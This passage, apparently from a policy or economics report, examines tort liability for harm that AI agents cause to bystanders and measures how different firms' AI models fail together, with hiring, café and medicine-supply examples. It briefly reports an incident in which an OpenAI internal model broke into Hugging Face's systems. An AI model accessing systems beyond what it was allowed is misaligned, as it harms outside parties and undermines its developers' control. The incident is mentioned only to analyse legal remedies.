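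Product liability has long protected bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court let people in one car sue over an alleged defect in the car that hit them, reasoning that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. It is less certain that an AI system is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, bring product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Hugging Face would have a different problem with such a claim, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for OpenAI's internal use only. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) counts internal use among the limits on product liability's scope.

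Under product liability, the rival would also sue the company that built the agent rather than the café. Making the developer pay does little to get the café to check, just as it does little to get the doctor to check in the model by De Chiara and colleagues.

### Money lost without damage to anything

The rival's main obstacle to compensation is that it lost only sales, and none of its property was damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts seldom make a careless stranger pay for it.

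In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), workmen digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. The factory would also have made £1,767 from four more batches while the power was off. The Court of Appeal awarded the first two amounts, because they followed from physical damage to the metal, and refused the third. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of households out of the area.

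Judges worry that without the rule, one careless act could create endless claims. Bishop (1982), in *Economic Loss in Tort*, defended the rule on economic grounds, arguing that such losses are often transfers, like the $400 of the rival's $500 that went to other cafés. But the rule also bars recovery of the remaining $100, which was not transferred, and it would bar recovery of the full $500 if every café in town had run out.

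The victims in the real cases have more legal recourse than the rival does. Defamation law covers lost business, and discrimination law covers lost wages. Hugging Face could point to interference with its servers, and California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer system sue for the cost of an intrusion. But that law applies to someone who knowingly gains access without permission, and it is unclear whether a company counts as knowing what its agent "knew".

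### Proof of cause

Even when the law recognises a bystander's kind of loss, the bystander has to show that the system caused it. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for a job. A careful recruiter would have turned down 50 of them without an interview, and a faulty AI screener turns down 80. The fault caused 30 of the 80 rejections, but nobody can tell which 30. Each rejected applicant can show only a 37.5% chance that the fault caused their rejection. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's mistake was more likely than not the cause, so all 80 would lose.

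If the careful recruiter would have turned down only 30, the chance would rise to 62.5%. All 80 could then win, including 30 who lost nothing. The rule can therefore make a firm pay too little or too much, depending on how bad the fault is.

Discrimination law partly avoids this difficulty by letting claimants rely on group statistics. If a hiring method rejects far more older applicants than younger ones, the employer may have to justify it even if nobody meant to discriminate. Workday has argued that the federal age law doesn't give job applicants this kind of claim. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the district court hearing Mobley's case went the other way in 2017, according to HR Dive. The numbers have to exist as well, and Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages. (Applicants may also lose far more when many employers reject them with similar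 models, which the section on simultaneous failures takes up.)

### Agents from several suppliers

Proof gets harder when agents from different companies work together. Suppose the café's ordering agent, built by company X, asks a forecasting agent from company Y how much milk to buy. The forecasting agent replies "40", meaning litres. The ordering agent interprets this as crates and sends the order to the wholesaler's sales agent, built by company Z, which accepts it without question. Each agent did roughly what its maker designed it to do.

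Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2026), explains why existing rules fit this case badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance, but here one agent chose another while the job was under way. An employer is liable for its employees because it authorised their work, but nobody at the café authorised the forecasting agent. A court could hold several companies jointly responsible, but to divide the blame it would need a record of what passed between the agents, and most systems don't keep one. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and rules on how to split liability, perhaps with a presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

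In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system. That description fits X, Y, Z, the café and the wholesaler. Holding the café responsible to outsiders, and letting it recover from its suppliers by contract, would do the most to improve the café's incentives, because the café chose to delegate. Logs would then matter more for the café's claims against its suppliers than for outsiders' claims against the café, though the rival would still need to know that the café caused the shortage.

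### The law in December 2026

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint against OpenAI relies on this law. The law removes only that defence, so a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or blame another company. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence. Its wording applies to all of them, but each can still blame the others' agents, so her practical concern remains.

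The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Several companies can each be liable for the full amount, which should help claimants when a chain of agents is involved.

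The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. Only individuals can claim. The directive would greatly help a cyclist injured by a delivery robot, but it would not help the rival café, Hugging Face or an applicant whose only loss is a job.

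A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the applicant by making negligence claims easier. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that a company's breach of certain duties had caused the AI output in question. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Each country's own law still governs these negligence claims.

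### Firms that can't pay

A bystander who wins in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this limit weakens a firm's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and spending $3 million on precautions would reduce that chance to 4%. The precautions would reduce the expected loss by $6 million, but the firm saves money by not taking them, because its expected liability without them is only $1 million.

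The precaution costs $3 million and lowers society's expected loss by $6 million, from $10 million to $4 million. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 million it has. Its own expected payment falls only from $1 million to $400,000, so it will spend no more than $600,000 on the precaution. It takes only as much care as it would if the accident caused $10 million in losses. For the actual accident, r_b is at most 0.1, even if the law makes the firm liable for the whole loss.

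Negligence is a more lenient rule than strict liability, but it can make a firm with few assets take more care, as long as the court knows which precautions to expect. Suppose the same precaution costs $800,000. Under strict liability the firm won't buy it, because doing so would save only $600,000. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. If the court regards this precaution as reasonable care, buying it saves the whole $1 million, so the firm buys it.

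A firm's valuation is a poor guide to what it could pay in damages. Character.AI was once valued at more than $1 billion. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. The lawsuits may have had little to do with the bankruptcy, and Character.AI had agreed in January to settle several of them, including Garcia's. Still, the $1 billion valuation would have greatly overstated the money available for future claims. Compulsory insurance, discussed in the section on remedies, is one possible answer.

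### Whether to extend liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should pay for much more of the harm they cause, and that courts should treat developing and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. In a negligence case, the court looks for a precaution the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this lets developers off too easily when nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. The sensible precaution may have been not to release the system at all, which courts seldom consider.

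Weil also proposes a remedy for losses too large for anyone to pay. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident that its developer can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster that it can't. The disaster adds $100,000 to the expected harm, as much as the smaller accident does. If courts charge the developer an extra $10 million whenever the smaller accident happens, its expected payments cover both. Weil would award these extra, punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness when the accident was a near miss for something much worse. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind.

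Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits that developers can't charge for. A free medical chatbot might bring the public $5 million of benefits and cause $2 million of harm, while its developer earns $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer would shut it down, and the public would lose $3 million on balance. Under negligence, a careful developer would keep it running. Weil's supporters can reply that governments should subsidise useful products directly instead of leaving injured people to pay for them. That is a good answer in principle, but it depends on governments paying the subsidy.

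Ramakrishnan also wants to extend liability, but by having courts recognise claims for economic and emotional harm when a model acts much as a human wrongdoer would. Courts would also let a jury decide such cases without further proof that the developer was careless. Both changes could benefit Hugging Face. They also weaken Weil's complaint that negligence is too hard to prove, at least where a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

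Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree more sharply about how liability affects information about risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although everyone else relies on them to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects "perverse", and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. Weil also starts from the fact that developers know the most about their systems, but concludes that they should therefore bear the cost of getting it wrong.

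Both can be right, because looking for a danger is different from telling people about it. A developer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to look for faults it can fix. Under strict liability, it also can't avoid paying by staying ignorant, whereas under negligence, a memo showing that its staff knew of the fault may lose it the case. But neither rule gives it a reason to tell a victim who would otherwise never find out. Hugging Face didn't know whose models had broken in until OpenAI told it. OpenAI did so despite the risk of a lawsuit, which is slight evidence against Ramakrishnan's argument, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and another company might have kept quiet.

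None of this would help the rival café, because ordering too much milk is not abnormally dangerous and doesn't resemble a crime. Courts could adopt either of the two proposals, and an assessor could still set r_b at zero for a loss like the rival's.

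## Measuring whether different firms' AI systems fail together

One firm's records are enough to start estimating the losses to the firm, its customers and some bystanders. Estimating the joint-failure loss requires records from several firms, because that loss depends on how often their failures coincide. Suppose two cafés each receive a wrong order in 5 weeks out of 50. If the failures are unrelated, both cafés should receive wrong orders in the same week about once in 100 weeks. Three such weeks in the 50 would be six times the expected number, and chance alone would produce that many only about once in 200 such comparisons.

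Few firms share records like these, so most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers ask many models the same questions and look at which questions each model gets wrong.

### Why failures coincide

| Cause | Example | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One provider goes down | No café using that provider's models can order on Monday morning | The provider's status page and incident log, set against the times of the firms' failures |
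| Different models make the same error | Two companies' models both read "40" as crates when it means litres | Each model's answers to the same questions, with known right answers |
| Different models read the same bad input | The wholesaler's price list shows milk at a tenth of its price, and every agent stocks up | A record of what each system read, and a rerun with the input corrected |

Outages are the easiest shared failures to identify. On 23 November 2026, many models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, began returning errors at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 1 hour 18 minutes and quotes Anthropic's status page, which listed Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the affected models. A firm that kept one Claude model as a backup for another may have had no working backup that morning.

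Providers' internal logs also show why a service failed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Users' complaints are weaker evidence, because they show that services failed at the same time but not that they had a common cause. Kapoor (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* that people had trouble with all three services on 3 September, according to the outage tracker Downdetector. One outage might have led to another, if people who couldn't reach one chatbot switched to another and overloaded it.

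Telling a shared error from a shared bad input is harder, because in both cases several working systems do the same wrong thing. Correcting the input and running the systems again can separate the two. If the agents order sensibly from a corrected price list, the list was at fault. Sometimes the agents are at fault too, since a careful buyer would have questioned milk listed at a tenth of its usual price, and agents that all failed to do so share a weakness.

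### Agreement when both models are wrong

The simplest measure of shared error is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If each question has four options and both models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they will agree 33% of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, and pairs of models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Average agreement there was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed. Kim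 and colleagues knew of no public explanation for this.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard after controlling for accuracy and other known features. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

The same pattern can appear in specialist work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

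This is good evidence of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors. But the baseline of one in three is probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models might choose the same one. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which could be rare even if they always give the same wrong answer when it happens.

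### Error correlation

To find out how often models fail together, researchers can score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlation between two models' scores. A correlation of 0 means that one model's failures say nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always fail on the same questions. For two models with the same failure rate p and error correlation ρ:

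**Chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If two models each fail on 8% of questions and their failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.64% of questions. If their failures have a correlation of 0.56, both fail on 4.8%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports similar figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three models judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. In a comparison of six models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

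Forecasts need a different calculation, because a forecast of 70% isn't simply right or wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Some models might have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation then rose slightly, to 0.78.

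These numbers overstate how much the models have in common, because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two forecasters guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Both errors would tend to be negative when an event happened and positive when it didn't. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the comparison would be more convincing if people had answered the same 568 questions.

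A few extreme questions can also inflate a correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83. It was lower but still high, between 0.64 and 0.67, under methods that give less weight to extreme questions.

### Similarity adjusted for chance

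Two very accurate models will agree most of the time because both are usually right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this by comparing the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong with the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If each were right half the time, they would match on 50%.

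Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even if one model chose B and the other chose C. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replaced it with a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

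Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. This distinguishes a model that is 99% sure of an answer from one that is 51% sure. Chance agreement is what independent models would produce if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

**Chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)**

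Here q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. If the questions have different numbers of options, the division uses an average. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer a set of four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 70% right, and they give the same answer on 80%. By chance, they would both be right on 49% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7) and choose the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), for a total of 52%. CAPA is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

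Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both question sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this pattern holds for the newest models, firms that upgrade will each see fewer failures, but a larger share of those failures will coincide with other firms' failures.

### Allowing for hard questions

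Models might also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two unrelated models each fail on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model fails on 25% of the whole set, so multiplying those rates would suggest that both fail on 6.25% of questions. They actually both fail on 10.25%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters by estimating a difficulty for every combination of question and answer option on the same two leaderboards. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models on Helm it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.)

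The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the calculation will attribute their shared errors to hard questions. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with OpenAI's models alone, which showed almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models. They concluded that Helm's models are too alike to show whether models' errors are excessively correlated. The more varied Hugging Face models formed clusters that seemed to match their developers, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some real monoculture.

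Hossain and colleagues partly avoided the problem by estimating difficulty from a separate group of weaker models. After this adjustment, the average correlation among their six frontier models barely changed on one dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. So difficulty for weaker models explains little of the correlation among the strongest ones. Some questions may still mislead only strong models.

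Whether to adjust the joint-failure rate for task difficulty depends on how the rate will be used. A wholesaler that receives wrong orders from ten cafés in one week loses the same amount whether the task was hard or the models shared a quirk, so the unadjusted rate is the right one for estimating the loss from joint failures. The adjusted rate is more useful for deciding whether the cafés should use different models, since switching models won't prevent failures on tasks that every model gets wrong.

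### Capability and provider

Many delegated tasks involve choosing an amount, such as how much to buy, rather than picking the one right answer to a multiple-choice question. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its trades.

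Ross and colleagues then estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap and subtracted that response, leaving a residual, the trading that the gap didn't explain. They calculated the correlation between residuals for each of the 21 pairs among the seven models. Pairs with higher average capability had more similar residuals, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings. Test scores and whether the models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs. With users' ratings in place of test scores, the figure was 48%. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

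The finding about capability fits those of Kim and Goel, but the finding about providers is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they are less informative than 21 separate observations. A residual is also not necessarily a mistake, since a model that buys a little more when prices have been rising may be acting sensibly.

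### The variance floor

Ross and colleagues use these correlations to show why adding more models helps less than people might expect. Suppose there are N models. Each has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors spread, and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total error has two parts. The models' own variances contribute Nσ². There are also N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different models, and each contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average error:

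**Variance of the average = σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

The first term in the last expression shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many models there are. Averaging lets one model's overestimate cancel another's underestimate, but it can't cancel an error that every model makes in the same direction.

In the panel experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor, ρσ², was 0.010, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.48.

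| Number of models | Variance if errors are independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 4 | 0.0053 | 0.0128 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Averaging two models instead of using one removes half of the variance that averaging could remove. Even averaging an unlimited number of models would reduce the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, by only about 31%.

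A wholesaler that supplies 100 cafés has to meet their total order. If the cafés' ordering errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the total error would typically be 10 times as large as one café's. With a correlation of 0.48 between the cafés' errors, it would be about 70 times as large.

The same arithmetic gives an effective number of independent models, N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, so the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For Spiro's three forecasters, the formula gives about 1.2, slightly below the 1.3 that Spiro reports. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit, and that the effective number levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1.

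The floor is fixed only while the average correlation and the variance stay the same, and adding models that make different mistakes lowers it. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

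In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the residual into a part common to models of one family, a part common to all agents because of their shared surroundings, and a part unique to each agent. If families have nothing else in common, the correlation between models of different families equals the share of the variance that comes from shared surroundings, which mixing families can't remove. But the findings of Kim and Goel suggest that families do have more in common, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text, so a correlation between families probably reflects both shared errors and shared inputs. Changing the input separates the two more reliably. Ross and colleagues did this in simulated markets by giving every agent the same misleading commentary.

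### Evidence that models still differ

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. It found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Varying the prompt produced some diversity even within a single model. The paper places the real situation between a monoculture and its opposite, in which equally accurate models give people very different outcomes.

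AI systems' errors can be highly correlated even if the systems rarely all fail at once. In the test on Colombian law, all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, though a majority failed far more often. Which figure matters depends on the harm. The rate at which all systems fail matters for a job applicant who may need only one employer to say yes. Failures shared by only some systems matter for a wholesaler, which may run out of milk when a third of its customers order too much.

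Firms that word the same request differently may still get similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a test of 42 models on 30 open-ended prompts, each with four rewordings. The average similarity in meaning between a model's responses was 0.82 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.78 when the wording changed. But firms' instructions differ in more than wording. For example, one café may tell its agent never to run out of milk, while another may tell its agent never to waste any.

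### From tests to deployments

In a test, every model gets the same questions, but two firms' systems usually handle different tasks at different times. Both cafés' agents may lose track of old orders once their records grow too long, but if one café's records fill up in March and the other's in June, the wholesaler doesn't face both errors at once. A correlation measured across questions shows what would happen if both systems were given the same problem. Their failures would be correlated in time only if something, such as a holiday or a software update, gave both systems that problem at once.

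Human checks also change the result, by an amount that depends on the measure. Suppose two firms' models each fail 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, and a reviewer at each firm independently catches 80% of the errors. The chance that both firms fail drops from 4.8% to 0.19%, and the correlation drops to about 0.10, but the firms still fail together about seven times as often as independent firms with the same failure rate would. Review would provide less protection if the reviewers tended to miss the same plausible mistakes.

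Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an audit of nine commercial models for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, the models all succeeded or all failed more often than expected from their accuracy.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the recommendations had been unrelated, the average rejection rate of about 42% would have led to ten rejections for roughly one applicant in 6,000. Part of the explanation is that some employers shared a model. More than one employer used each of 42 models, though few people had applied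 to two employers with the same one.

Different models also often used the same data about an applicant, because Pymetrics scored people on how they played a set of games and reused the results for 330 days. An applicant who had a bad headache on the day of the games could have failed everywhere without any model making an error. Some applicants may also have been a poor fit for every job they tried.

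For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, with no single vendor doing the screening. Rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. That supports blaming the common vendor, but the earlier researchers had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which removed one ordinary reason for the same person to be rejected repeatedly. Together, the two datasets show that rejections coincide under one vendor, but not how much of that comes from the models.

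### Counting vendors

People who assess joint failures often wrongly assume that different vendors' systems fail independently. If a firm's two AI agents each fail on 8% of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will work only about 40% of the time when the first fails, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. Two suppliers may also sell the same underlying model under different names, in which case the second adds even less protection. An assessor therefore needs to know which model each product runs on, where it runs and what data it reads.

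A second vendor is still useful. A 40% chance of a correct answer is worth having, and a vendor with its own infrastructure protects well against an outage at the first. It protects less well against errors that the models share, and it may not help at all if both agents read the wholesaler's faulty price list.

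## What simultaneous failures cost

Correlation between failures raises the expected cost only if losses grow faster than the number of failures. If two cafés fail and each failure ruins $2,000 worth of milk, the total is $4,000 whether they fail in the same week or in different weeks. When losses do grow faster, the usual reason is that substitutes run out. A hospital that can't get milk from one wholesaler will try a second, and it goes without only if the second has none either.

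### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten firms supply medicines to the hospitals in one region, and each relies on an AI model to process orders. Each firm has a 2% chance, q, of a model fault in any year. All amounts in this example are in thousands of dollars. If one firm fails, its hospitals buy from the other nine, and the delay and extra expense cost them 300. If K firms fail together, their hospitals compete for the same spare stock, and the cost to each failed firm's hospitals rises to 300 × K. The total for all K firms is the joint-failure loss:

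**Joint-failure loss = 300 × K²**

Two simultaneous failures cost 1,200, twice as much as two separate ones. Ten cost 30,000, or $30 million.

To find the expected yearly loss, we need the average value of K², written E[K²]. Let X₁ equal 1 if the first firm fails during the year and 0 if it doesn't, and define X₂ and the rest in the same way for all N firms. K is the sum of these, so K² contains N terms like X₁² and N(N − 1) terms like X₁X₂. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, X₁² is the same as X₁, and its average is q. X₁X₂ equals 1 only if both firms fail, and the chance of that, from the previous section, is q² + ρq(1 − q), where ρ is the correlation between the two firms' failures. Adding up all the terms gives:

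**E[K²] = Nq + N(N − 1)[q² + ρq(1 − q)]**

| Correlation ρ | Expected number of failures | Chance that two given firms both fail | E[K²] | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.236 | 70.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.02% | 1.118 | 335.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% | 2 | 600 |

The firms fail equally often in all three rows, but the expected loss is about 8.5 times as large when they always fail together as when their failures are unrelated.

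The formula includes a loss of 300 even when one firm fails alone, so 60 (0.2 × 300) of each total is unrelated to firms failing together. Only the remaining 10.8, 275.4 or 540 is a joint-failure loss. An assessor who has already counted the 300 among customers' or bystanders' losses should add only that remainder.

If the region instead has so much spare stock that each failure costs 300 however many firms fail, the expected loss is 60 at every level of correlation. Correlation still changes how the losses are spread over time. With unrelated failures, at least one firm fails in about 18% of years, and usually only one. With perfectly correlated failures, no firm fails in 98% of years and all ten fail in the other 2%. The standard deviation of the yearly loss rises from about 133 to 420. That matters to an insurer that covers all ten firms, because it has to be able to pay 3,000 at once.

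Sharing a model can save money on repairs. If each model has a 2% yearly fault rate and finding and correcting a fault costs 100, ten firms with ten unrelated models should expect to spend 20 a year in total. Ten firms with one shared model should expect to spend 2, because one repair fixes the fault for everyone. Where losses just add up, that saving of 18 is a good reason to share. In the medicines example, it is far smaller than the extra 529.2 in expected losses. A more reliable shared model would reduce those losses, but its yearly fault rate would have to be about 0.24% to bring the expected loss back down to 70.8.

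### Why firms choose the same model

A medicine supplier has a 2% chance of a fault whether or not its competitors use the same model. The extra loss when suppliers fail together falls on the hospitals, so the supplier has little reason to consider it when choosing a model. It and the other nine suppliers will probably each buy the cheapest or most accurate model.

A firm's own losses from a failure can also shrink as more of its competitors fail with it, even while the cost to society rises. Hospitals that can't get medicines from one supplier may move to a competitor for good. If every supplier is down, they have nowhere to move to, and they may blame the company that made the suppliers' AI model.

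Sharing an algorithm can hurt firms even when nothing breaks down, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make mistakes independently.

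Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The pool contains one outstanding applicant and many ordinary ones. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that applicant near the bottom.

| Firm's method | Competitor's method | Firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 37.5% |
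| Algorithm | Recruiter | 52.5% |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 32.5% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% |

With two recruiters, the outstanding applicant has a 75% chance of getting a job, because both recruiters would have to miss them. With the shared algorithm, the chance is 70%, because the second firm can't correct the first firm's mistake. Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method its competitor uses, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this social dilemma to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

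In this example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, it isn't worthwhile for both firms to adopt the algorithm, and above it, both gain. The effects that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. In one case with two firms and three applicants, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard way of modelling errors in rankings, sharing made no difference.

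*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the harm. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) In a more general version of the hiring model, firms that each choose for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total. That is reassuring about ordinary hiring mistakes, but the limit doesn't apply to losses like the hospitals', which fall on people who aren't players in the game.

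### Banks that diversify in the same way

A firm might try to protect itself by using two models instead of one. *Individual Versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies the equivalent problem in banking. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail, but if every bank holds the same mix of assets, they are more likely to fail together.

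Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated assets. In any year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing a fifth of its value and a 2% chance of losing half. A bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its money. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 12% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1.44%. If both split their money evenly between the two assets, they survive if one asset loses a fifth and the other holds its value, and each bank's chance of failing drops to about 5%. But they now hold the same portfolio, so the chance that both fail is also about 5%.

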